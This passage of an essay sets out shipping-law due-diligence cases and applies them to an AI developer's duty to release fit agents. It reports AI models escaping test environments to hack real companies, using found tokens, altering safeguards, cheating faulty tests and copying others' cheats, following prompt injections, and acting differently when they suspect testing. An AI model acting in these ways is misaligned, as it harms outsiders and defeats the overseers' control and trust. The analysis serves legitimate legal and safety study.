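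By then the owner knew, through Mammoet, that the cranes had double hooks and which tests the builders had run. It also knew that the first heavy cargo would exceed the cranes' ordinary rating. Its certificates mentioned the cranes' safe working load but not a test of the hooks. Gloster found that any competent heavy-lift operator would have understood that hook loads change with the angle, and would have insisted on a certificate for a hook test. Mammoet did not notice that there was no certificate for this test, which would have taken about an hour.

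The owner's defence seemed reasonable. It argued that it had received the usual certificates, and that a buyer need not repeat years of testing or scrutinise the paperwork for gaps. Lloyd's Register itself had not noticed anything missing. Gloster replied that Mammoet had duties of its own and could not "shelter behind" the certifiers' satisfaction, particularly when it was an expert in lifting and had chosen the unusual hooks. A less expert buyer of a standard ship might have had a better defence, since the inspection must be careful and skilled but need not uncover everything.

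Late in the trial the owner also argued that it could assume the foundry had proof-tested the hooks. Gloster held that the owner had raised this argument too late, and that it would have failed anyway. The foundry stage had produced several certificates about the hooks' metal, but none recorded a load test. She reasoned that Lloyd's Register's rules on testing would be pointless if buyers could assume that somebody earlier had done a safety test. On this view a buyer may rely on someone else's test only if there is some record of it.

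The owner was also liable for someone else's negligence after delivery. The load exceeded the cranes' normal limit of 400 tonnes each, so Mammoet asked Lloyd's Register for a temporary exemption to raise the limit to 424 tonnes. Mammoet's lifting plan did not clearly show the double hooks. The surveyor granted the exemption without inspecting the cranes, but certified that he had inspected them. Gloster called this a "rubber stamping exercise" and found that the owner had not shown that the exemption was granted without negligence.

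Lloyd's Register's mistakes therefore had different legal consequences before and after 16 February. Before that date, it was checking the ship for the firms that were building the ship and its equipment. Afterwards, it was working for the owner to prepare the owner's ship for a particular cargo. The owner accepted that it was responsible for Lloyd's Register's work after that date, so Gloster did not have to decide the point. Wright had suggested in *Angliss* that a carrier might not be liable for a classification society's error, because such societies hold a "public and quasi-judicial position". It is therefore less certain than the result in *The Happy Ranger* might suggest how far a carrier is responsible for a certifier that acts as an independent authority rather than as its adviser.

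For the owner to be liable, the negligence also had to cause the loss. During the lift the forward crane's display showed 426 tonnes, two above the exempted limit, and Mammoet's managing director, without consulting Lloyd's Register, told the crew to carry on. Gloster thought this was negligent but did not hold the owner liable for it, because the defective hook would probably have broken anyway. The missing test did cause the loss, because if it had been done, the cylinder would never have hung from that hook.

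### Owners who help with the design

Lord Keith qualified the limit on work done before delivery. A future owner that helps design the ship or supervise her construction can be responsible for unfitness that it caused or should have detected during the building work. The owner is liable for its own negligence, and the builders do not become its agents. That negligence takes effect when the owner puts the ship into service and knows, or ought to know, of the defect.

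Wright had recognised something similar, giving the example of a carrier that makes more room for cargo by leaving out a cofferdam, an empty space between two compartments of a ship, although the best opinion is that the cofferdam is necessary. He also thought that a carrier might be liable if the naval architect it employed to supervise the design missed something that was a definite error by the standards of the time.

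Operators use double hooks because they allow a lower hook height, and the one on the *Happy Ranger* failed because of its casting, not its design. But by choosing a double hook, Mammoet had made the ordinary crane test inadequate, and it was well placed to realise this. Gloster held that the owner was not liable for other people's mistakes during testing but "retained the knowledge" it had acquired there. The marine insurer Steamship Mutual draws the same lesson in *Hooked Up* (2010), which emphasises how early the owner's representative became involved.

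An owner can also be liable for failing to act on information from the builder. In *Standard Oil Company of New York v. Clan Line of Steamers, Limited* (1923), the House of Lords held shipowners liable because they had not passed the builders' loading instructions on to the ship's master. The builders had supplied the instructions, and the failure occurred within the owners' own organisation.

A rule that counts knowledge against buyers gives only a limited advantage to those who stay away from the yard. A buyer that learns nothing during construction must still arrange a skilled inspection at handover, and courts ask what it ought to have known as well as what it knew. Staying away would not have helped Mammoet much, because the hooks were visibly double and the certificates visibly incomplete.

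### Other people's functions

Timing cannot explain every limit on a carrier's responsibility, because some people make a ship dangerous after the carrier has taken control of it. The container ship *Kapitan Sakharov* was on a short voyage in the Gulf in July 1993 when a container on its deck exploded. The fire spread to a hold containing eight tanks of isopentane, a liquid more flammable than petrol. The ship sank shortly after midnight, and two seamen died. The trial judge found that the explosion came from undeclared dangerous cargo, probably an unstable chemical; the container most likely to have held it was supposed to contain rubber hose.

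A container line that had lost its own cargo argued that the shipowner's non-delegable duty covered the hidden chemical. The shipowner would then have had to show that everyone who made, packed, transported or stored the goods before shipment had been diligent, even though the shipowner could not have known what was in the container. Counsel admitted that this was "at the frontier of the due diligence argument".

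In *Northern Shipping Company v Deutsche Seereederei Gmbh & Ors*, the Court of Appeal rejected the argument that the carrier was responsible for the shipper's failures. In the leading judgment, Auld (2000) agreed that the dangerous container made the ship unseaworthy, but found no lack of diligence by the shipowner in that respect. The carrier in *The Muncaster Castle* had given a contractor part of its own job. Packing a container and describing its contents are the shipper's job, so a shipper that does them badly is not doing the carrier's work badly.

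Auld also relied on the practical point that shippers' containers normally arrive under a customs seal, so the carrier cannot look inside. He would require a carrier to verify the declared contents only if something put it "on notice" of a problem. Like Wright, he objected to a duty with no natural end, which he called "infinite liability in time, place and people". He also asked why a carrier should be liable for hidden defects in a ship's cargo when it is not liable for hidden defects that the ship had before it acquired her.

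The same shipowner was liable for how its officers stowed the isopentane. They had put the tanks in a hold with no mechanical ventilation, contrary to international safety rules and the Russian rules based on them. The officers had consulted the Russian rules but misunderstood them, and Lord Justice Brooke saw no reason to excuse them because they had done their "honest but incompetent best". Deciding where to stow a declared cargo is the carrier's function, so this mistake was the shipowner's own breach. The shipowner also lost most of its claim against the line that had shipped the undeclared chemical. It could recover for the damage from the first explosion and fire, but not for the loss of the ship, because its own lack of diligence had helped to sink her.

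A carrier could invoke this limit too easily if it could define its own functions. In the 2021 case about a defective passage plan, the shipowners relied on *The Kapitan Sakharov* to argue that planning the route was the job of the master and his officers. The UK Supreme Court rejected the comparison because the ship was in the owners' orbit and they had entrusted the officers with preparing her. The shipper in *The Kapitan Sakharov* was acting on its own account, before the carrier had any control over the goods.

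### Defects that care would not reveal

The Hague Rules contain a separate exception for "latent defects not discoverable by due diligence", but people also use "latent" to mean merely hidden. Everybody in *The Happy Ranger* agreed that the hook had a latent defect, yet the owner still lost because a test it should have asked for would have revealed the defect.

Whether a hidden defect excuses the carrier depends on whose diligence counts. Lord Keith was strict about negligent repairs but more lenient towards the carrier about defects that existed before it had the ship. These can be latent "however caused", provided that the carrier and any competent experts it employs could not have found them with due diligence. If a builder and a later repairer make the same mistake, such as leaving a nut loose where no reasonable inspection would find it, the carrier is liable only for the repairer's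 mistake.

Reasonable care does not require every precaution that might have worked. Steamship Mutual recounts a case about a ship whose engine failed in 1957 because of a crack in the reduction gear, which Lloyd's Register's surveyors had not found. Lord Devlin said the court had to decide whether a prudent surveyor should have felt it necessary to do more, not whether some other method offered a better chance of finding the crack. By that standard the missing hook test was an easy case, because the test was quick, customary and directed at the exact risk the design had created.

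### Parts from general stock

When a carrier already has the ship, Gard distinguishes work on that particular ship, such as a repair, from work for shipping in general, such as making navigational equipment that is supplied from stock. If an item of the second kind is defective, Gard thinks it arguable that the carrier need only have chosen a reputable supplier, and is not liable for carelessness in the factory. Gard published this view in 2009, based on advice it had received, and noted that no court had tested it.

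The distinction fits the reasons behind the other limits fairly well. A factory worker who makes radar sets for any buyer is not preparing a particular carrier's ship, and may have finished before the carrier placed an order. Wright mentioned pumps and proprietary machines when he explained why a carrier's liability for builders would have no end. But he was discussing equipment in a ship that the carrier did not yet have, and the date the ship enters the carrier's orbit does not help decide whether the carrier is responsible for a part it buys afterwards.

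Even if Gard is right, the carrier would probably be responsible for the people who choose, check and install the part. Lord Radcliffe thought the relevant inspection included checks by anyone working for the carrier whose job was to make sure that a contractor did not accept defective materials or use defective tools. The carrier would therefore be liable if an installer carelessly fitted an obviously faulty radar set, even if it were not liable for the factory's mistakes.

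Some parts, such as the *Happy Ranger*'s hooks, are neither standard stock nor made for one ship. The foundry cast them in a batch to the crane maker's specifications. It is unclear whether Gard's argument would have protected the owner if Mammoet had ordered a replacement from the same batch after delivery. The more closely a supplier works to the carrier's requirements, the harder it is to deny that the supplier is helping to make the carrier's ship fit.

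### The limits as a test

No court has arranged these limits in a single order. The order below is an inference from the cases, and its wording could apply to any company responsible for the fitness of a product that others helped make.

1. Did the company own the product, control it or have it in its service when somebody did the careless work? If not, go to question 4.
2. Was the work part of the company's own job of making the product fit, even if a specialist did it? If not, go to question 4.
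3. Did the worker do it for this product, rather than make a standard part for any buyer? If so, the company is liable for harm the carelessness caused. If not, it has an arguable but untested defence for the maker's carelessness, and question 4 still applies.
4. Would reasonable care by the company, or by anyone checking the product for it, have revealed the problem in time to prevent the harm? The answer depends on the company's expertise and on what it knew, including anything it learned while helping with the design. A product that it takes over calls for skilled inspection, while another party's sealed goods call for a check only if there is some warning. If reasonable care would have been enough, the company is liable for the failure to take it. If not, the company is not liable, and the victim must look to whoever did the careless work.

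## What would it mean for an AI agent to be fit for release?

The container ship *CMA CGM Libra* was unseaworthy when it left Xiamen, in China, for Hong Kong on 18 May 2011, because its officers had not written a warning on one of the charts. This was so even though the master was competent and the officers had every chart and notice they needed.

This ship's defective passage plan led the UK Supreme Court to restate the carrier's duty in 2021. An official notice on board warned that many depths in and around the port were shallower than the charts showed. The notice also gave a safe minimum depth for the buoyed channel leading out to sea, so a prudent navigator who read all of it would have stayed in the channel. The officers did not copy the warning onto the chart or into the plan. On the way out, the master decided to leave the channel, and the ship ran onto an uncharted shoal. Salvage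 cost about $9.5 million. The trial judge thought the master would probably have stayed in the channel if the warning had been marked on the chart.

### How courts judge a ship

The judge applied the prudent-owner test, which first appeared in the 1900 edition of Carver's treatise on carriage by sea. Under this test, a ship is unfit if a prudent owner who knew of the defect would have repaired it before sailing. Because the test presumes knowledge of the defect, a ship can be unfit even if its real owner did not know about it. The owner's ignorance matters only to the separate question of due diligence.

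Carver wrote that an owner need not provide a perfect ship. Fitness depends on the ship, the cargo and the voyage. In a 1915 case, a ship was unfit to carry lemons from Naples to Marseille, though it would presumably have been fit to carry coal. It had earlier called at Mombasa, where there was plague, so the authorities at Marseille were bound to fumigate it, which would damage the fruit.

Fitness also covers what the crew know. The CML CMI Database summarises the case of the *Eurasian Dream*, a car carrier that caught fire in 1998. The master and crew did not understand the hazards of carrying vehicles, and nobody had trained them to respond quickly to a fire. The ship carried plenty of documents, but many were irrelevant or obsolete, and it had no concise fire manual. The court asked whether a prudent owner would have sent the ship to sea with that crew and that level of training, and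 held it unseaworthy. Certificates of competence alone do not show that an owner took proper care in choosing a master.

The required standard rises as knowledge and practice improve, because courts judge a ship by the industry standards of its time. For example, the International Maritime Organisation, the UN's shipping agency, adopted guidelines on passage planning in 1999, and the practice was well established by 2011. The industry's standards must also be reasonable, so an owner cannot excuse carelessness by showing that everybody else was careless too.

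The test does not settle every case. The ship *Aquacharm* was loaded too heavily to pass through the Panama Canal. A prudent owner would have corrected the loading, but the mistake caused only delay and expense, so the ship was not unseaworthy. In borderline cases, a court must therefore first decide whether the problem affects safety enough to count as unseaworthiness.

Courts also allow for defects that someone will fix in time. An open porthole does not make a ship unseaworthy if the crew can easily reach it and would be expected to close it before water came in, but if cargo blocks the way to it, the ship is unfit when it sails. The UK Supreme Court asked what one would reasonably expect to happen, and rejected any rule that a defect never counts if the crew could fix it.

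### The prudent developer

No court is known to have applied this test to an AI agent, so this definition is an inference from the shipping cases. An agent is fit for release if it can handle the ordinary hazards of the uses its developer offers it for, with the tools and permissions it will have in those uses. It is unfit if it has a defect that a prudent developer who knew of it would have fixed before releasing the agent for such a use. The developer could fix the defect by retraining the model, removing a tool, requiring the user's approval for certain actions, or no longer offering the agent for that use.

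The tools and instructions belong in the definition because they can greatly change how the same model behaves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, describes tests in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38.0%. The rate fell to 7.4% when OpenAI gave that model a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval. Anthropic also found that safety instructions on its own website improved how Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. A court that considered only the model and ignored the instructions supplied with it would make the same mistake as a court that considered only the ship and ignored the passage plan, as the *Libra*'s owners wanted.

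Fitness may also depend on who will use the agent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organisations that apply for access to do beneficial work in those fields. Offering Mythos to everybody might be imprudent even though offering it to a vetted hospital laboratory is not.

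### Three defects

Suppose an agent asked to tidy one folder occasionally deletes files in others. A prudent developer would fix this before offering the agent for use on people's own computers, where some files will have no copy. The same defect might not matter if the agent works only on a disposable copy of the folder. It also might not matter if users can restore deleted files and would probably notice the loss in time, since the defect is then like a porthole that the crew can reach. But if the agent runs overnight and also empties the recycle bin, users may be unable to recover the files, just as a crew can't reach a porthole behind the cargo.

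It also matters whether a fix is available. In OpenAI's workplace tests, the approval policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of destructive actions from 2.9% to 0.0%. A developer that knew of the problem and left out such an easy precaution would struggle to call itself prudent. But developers do release models with known defects of a related kind. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Whether this made the model unfit would depend on how often it happened, how much harm it did and what the model had permission to change.

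A second agent reads web pages for its user and sometimes follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a page. Researchers call this prompt injection. Such pages are an ordinary hazard for an agent that browses the open web, as heavy weather is for a ship crossing an ocean, but an agent that reads only a company's own manuals may rarely encounter them.

No prudent developer could promise complete resistance. The security company Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 attacks of this kind, and OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a given scenario would succeed, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A prudent developer might accept the remaining risk for an agent that only summarises news articles, but would probably require approval for each payment if the agent could send money, because an attacker can keep trying until something works. The improvement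 between the two models suggests that an attack success rate that was acceptable when nobody could do better may become unacceptable once competitors have a workable remedy.

The third agent copies figures from invoices, and its developer discloses that it gets 2% of them wrong. Fitness does not require perfection, so the agent may be fit for an office where a clerk checks every figure. Calling it fit is harder to defend if the developer offers it for paying invoices automatically. Disclosure lets users guard against the errors, but it does not protect a supplier who has never seen the warning and goes unpaid.

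How the developer discloses the problem also matters. The *Libra*'s officers had the warning on board, but not on the document the master would look at when deciding where to steer. The *Eurasian Dream* had too many documents and no usable manual. By the same reasoning, a developer that mentions an error rate deep in a long technical report has not necessarily warned the person who switches on automatic payment, and a notice beside the switch would be much better.

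### What testing can show before release

Someone who knew everything about an agent could say whether it was fit, but a developer has to rely largely on tests. The limits of those tests therefore matter mainly in judging whether the developer was diligent. An agent that passes every reasonable test and then deletes a customer's records may have been unfit even though its developer took proper care.

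*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) identifies three weaknesses in the usual safety tests. The tests may cover too few of the ways people will use a model. Testers often choose unusually difficult prompts, so the results do not show how often a model will fail in ordinary use. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

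The OpenAI researchers tried a more realistic method. They took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted the bad replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Most of its forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the true rate.

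One forecast for GPT-5.4 was much worse. The researchers expected a form of cheating that they call calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering might reduce. Overall, the method was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model, though it was more accurate for most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially. A developer can therefore learn a good deal about common failures before release, but it cannot yet rely on the exact numbers.

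A harder problem is that models may recognize when they are being tested. The proof test of a ship's hook doesn't have this problem, because a hook that would break under a given load breaks whether or not anybody is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how well models detect tests, describes two possible distortions. A model may behave well because it is being watched, or behave badly because it has inferred that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

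There is some evidence that models act more safely when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks in which its written reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous tasks. But suspicion did not systematically determine the outcome. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response to a simulated test, then decided that the test probably required it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

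The second distortion complicates a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. When the instructions did not mention internet access, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The model often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and the Institute could not yet tell how much this had affected the model's actions, so the results might exaggerate the danger. But a developer could not safely dismiss them, because in real incidents in 2026, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope.

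Testers cannot solve the problem by counting how often a model mentions being tested, because a model that never mentions it may still be aware (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Anthropic has also looked for signs of awareness inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found awareness of a test was connected to a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic did not estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for the better. A court would find such an estimate more useful than the percentage of transcripts.

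Some evaluators have refused to draw conclusions when a model showed signs of recognising the test. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, had three days with GPT-6 Astra and found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo said that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were therefore not substantial evidence either way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model for the same reason. A developer could hardly treat such an answer as a certificate of fitness, but a prudent one might still release the agent with fewer permissions or closer monitoring than it would have chosen after a clean result.

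### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even perfectly realistic tests would leave considerable uncertainty about rare failures. If an agent fails each task with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When a developer sees no failures, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at the usual 95% confidence level is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small *p*, it is roughly 3/*n*.

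With 3,000 trials and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.1%. If people then give the agent 10 million tasks a day, the test result is consistent with as many as 10,000 failures a day, though the true number could be far lower, or zero. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that one failure does not make another more likely. Attackers break the first assumption by looking for cases that testers missed. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the forbidden systems that OpenAI had planted in a set of very difficult hacking exercises, but OpenAI likewise warns that this does not establish that the model would respect every boundary elsewhere.

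Larger tests do find failures. OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks taken from its employees' work, and its monitoring system flagged 34 of Astra's responses, or 0.063%, as serious misbehaviour. In one case the model found a secret access token and used it to read Slack messages without asking. In another it altered a safeguard so it could release unreviewed code. At the same rate, 10 million tasks a day would produce about 6,300 serious flags, although OpenAI cautions that its internal work differs from what outside customers do.

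The shipping cases do not settle how to treat numbers like these, because a court considers one ship on one voyage. A risk of 0.063% might be tolerable for a single task, but a developer releases the same agent for millions of tasks and usually pays for a fix only once. It seems right to expect a prudent developer to compare the cost of the fix with the total harm it would prevent. On that view, a defect too rare to worry the owner of one ship could make a widely used agent unfit, especially if each failure does serious damage. Ten thousand misplaced commas a day would be closer to the *Aquacharm*, since they cause inconvenience without making the agent unsafe.

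### Agents that work together

An agent that passes its tests alone may also fail when it works with others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests for the code was faulty, so a correct program could not pass it. Their instructions prohibited cheating, such as writing code that just returned the answer needed to pass the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or stop and report the fault.

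In the first experiment, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams where they could see a record of their teammates' earlier submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted each one. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record showed only honest work.

Both the acceptance mark and the sight of the cheat affected whether other agents cheated. When an AI reviewer read the submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as a form of permission and also shows other agents a method that works.

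Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and no submission carried a mark. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three further rounds, 12% of agents were cheating in networks where honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30% in networks without warnings. On a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

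The results also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid used only programming problems with a single faulty test and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so we can't tell from the study how often such cheating begins in real use. But the study shows that testing an agent alone can miss a serious defect. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson likewise concludes from real events that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups.

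The requirements of the prudent-developer test depend on what the developer offers. If it sells an agent for use in teams, the other agents' work is an ordinary hazard, and a prudent developer would test the agent in a team. Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see graded work by others, and that systems accept a submission only after it passes hidden tests. A developer that sells the shared workspace along with the agents could build in the hidden tests itself. A developer that offers an agent only for solitary work could more easily argue that the agent was fit for its intended use.

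### Where a standard could come from

Developers already publish safety frameworks that set out which dangers require extra precautions. These frameworks are of limited use as standards of fitness because they mainly concern catastrophic harm, and a model can fall far below their thresholds and still delete a customer's files. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level, and OpenAI released it with additional safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) deals with similarly extreme dangers, including the development of biological and chemical weapons.

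System cards are closer to what a court would need, because they report how often a model fails at particular kinds of work. But they do not contain an agreed pass mark. OpenAI compares Astra's workplace results only with those of its own earlier models, and an agent can be much safer than its predecessor without being fit. OpenAI also warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because the tests and grading methods change.

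A system card could nevertheless be important evidence. It may show that the developer tested carefully, but it may also show that the developer knew of a defect, and then a court would not have to imagine what a prudent developer would do with that knowledge. That risk might discourage developers from publishing what they find. Courts could limit the problem by treating failure to run an obvious test as a lack of diligence in itself, as the judge did with the *Happy Ranger*'s untested hook.

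Outside bodies could supply a more neutral standard. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that voluntary standards such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework can already influence how American courts decide negligence cases. They also cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not providing a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. The receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. Under both American negligence law and the shipping cases, a court can therefore use an industry's standards without letting the industry decide what is reasonable.

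A developer could object that this is not a settled standard. Before release, the developer would have to guess what a judge would later consider prudent, and the judge would already know what had gone wrong. Shipowners, by contrast, have classification societies, detailed international rules and centuries of experience to guide them.

They did not have all of these when the duty began. The prudent-owner test does not list required equipment, and courts worked out its meaning one dispute at a time. Passage planning is a recent example. In 2002 an English judge said it was "not a science" and emphasised that the owners had given their officers proper instructions. By 2021 the UK Supreme Court considered a ship likely to be unseaworthy if it sailed with no passage plan, or with one defective enough to endanger it. Lord Devlin's prudent-surveyor standard, from the cracked-gear case, also offers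 some protection against hindsight.

This reply is only partly convincing, because ships change more slowly than AI models. The *Libra* case took ten years to reach final judgment, whereas Anthropic described Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had released Mythos 5.2 by early November. A ruling about one agent might come long after its developer had withdrawn it. Case law would probably work best for lasting principles, such as requiring approval before an agent does something irreversible, and regulators or standards bodies would have to keep the numerical limits up to date.

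Developers would face this uncertainty even without a fitness duty. A court hearing an ordinary negligence claim would still have to decide what a reasonable developer would have done, with the same tests and the same lack of agreed limits.

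## Whose work would an AI developer have to answer for?

On four occasions in 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests that should have stayed inside a simulation. Anthropic examined the incidents that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. One outside firm had built all four test environments.

In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, took user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into another company's systems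 but stopped after identifying them as real. The fourth incident, which Anthropic has studied less closely, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

A fitness duty would make Anthropic liable for any negligence by the outside firm only if the firm was doing Anthropic's work. The duty would also have to apply before release, because the harm happened during testing.

### Who configured the tests

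The firm was Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities for several leading developers. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Irregular built the environments and chose the fictional name that matched a real company's. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access. The two companies had misunderstood each other about this access, and neither knew that the connection was open.

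In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular attributed the matching name to "human oversight" and acknowledged that it had unintentionally made internet access available. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. This left it unclear how each side expected the tests to run.

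Three other developers had incidents in Irregular's tests. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told it on 29 July that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website, mistaking it for part of the exercise. Meta disclosed in early August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports Irregular's reply that this was the same fault Anthropic had already disclosed. On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports Google's statement that the incidents did no damage and that the model stopped once it determined the systems belonged to real companies.

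The developers differed in how much responsibility they took. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is generous but does not admit legal liability. Meta attributed the open connection to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Google said it had made sure the three companies knew and had worked with its testing partner to change the partner's procedures. OpenAI also described a misconfigured environment, but promised to review how it agrees scope, isolation and monitoring with outside testers. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned whether Meta's own safeguards and containment were adequate, even given Irregular's mistake.

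In a separate incident that July, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI distinguishes this incident from those in outside firms' tests.

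The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in July, in an environment it ran itself. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and an OpenAI model took the other two. AISI found no resulting harm and accepted that its own design choices had enabled the behaviour to some degree.

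### Was Irregular doing the developers' work?

Under the legal tests applied to carriers, Irregular was probably doing part of the developers' own job, on models within their orbit. Anthropic describes cybersecurity tests as a critical step in releasing a model because the results help it design safeguards. The developer owned the model throughout and had supplied it for the test.

A developer could reply that Irregular's test was a standard product, like a ship's part supplied from general stock, because Irregular used the same scenario for several customers. This reply might work for the fictional name, which Irregular chose once, but it is weaker for the test runs. Irregular ran each test on a particular developer's model, so an open connection during the run resembles a badly fitted part more than a badly made one.

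Liability would also require somebody to have been careless, and Irregular's account leaves some doubt about whether anybody was. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist, who found that the account explained the matching name in three different ways, which imply a failure of process, an unavoidable limitation and an accident of timing. Only a failure of process would clearly be negligent. If somebody registered the real domain after Irregular had made a proper check, the match would be closer to a latent defect.

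Irregular also explains that the misbehaviour was hard to spot because developers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours, and the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. But these figures concern what the models did with the open connection. Somebody could have looked for the connection itself before the first run, just as somebody could have run the quick hook test on the *Happy Ranger*. Anthropic lists checking for the connection among the measures that might have prevented the incidents, and Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), considered it a matter of "basic control measures".

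If a court agreed, then under a fitness duty that covered testing, the victims would not have to argue over which company had misunderstood the other. The developer would be liable whether its own staff or Irregular's had been careless.

However, the developer might be liable even without such a duty. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on the environment's configuration when it needed several layers of defence. Its expanded monitoring of AI agents had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

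Anthropic had also made a questionable choice between two versions of Mythos 5, one trained with exercises meant to teach it to respect limits and one trained without them. It chose the version without them, which employees found much more usable, and now thinks that removing the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. A victim could present either failure as Anthropic's own negligence. A non-delegable duty would matter more in a case like *The Muncaster Castle*, where only the company's contractor had been careless.

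### Harm done before release

A duty that concerned only an agent's fitness for release would not cover these incidents. The internal research model was not offered to anyone, so it did not have to be fit for any use. Anthropic ran the other models without the filters its public products have, to measure what the models could do. It believes the filters on one of its public models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. A court could therefore find the public product fit even though an unfiltered version of the same model had already harmed a stranger.

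The shipping rules suggest an earlier starting point. A carrier's duty begins no later than loading, when other people's goods first come aboard, which may be days before the ship sails. The nearest equivalent for an agent is when it could first affect outsiders. The duty could not depend on the developer's intent, since Anthropic believed that its models had no outside connection. It would have to begin when the developer, or someone testing on its behalf, first runs the agent with tools that could harm outsiders if the containment failed.

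Developers test models partly to find out whether they are dangerous, so the law could not sensibly require a model to be safe before its first test. It could instead require developers to use due diligence to make the test itself fit, including its containment, instructions and monitoring.

The conditions that Anthropic announced in August for outside firms testing its unreleased models show what this might involve. By default, a test environment should have no internet access, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. The tester should have the model try to escape under close human supervision. The tester should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for a solution outside its limits. In the prompt, the tester should tell the model not to use the internet, not just that there is none. A monitor should watch each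 run and end it if the model exceeds its scope.

One company wrote these conditions after things had gone wrong, so a court might not hold earlier tests to them. That would not excuse everyone, because AISI says its choices were common practice but also that it did not reconsider the risks quickly enough as models improved.

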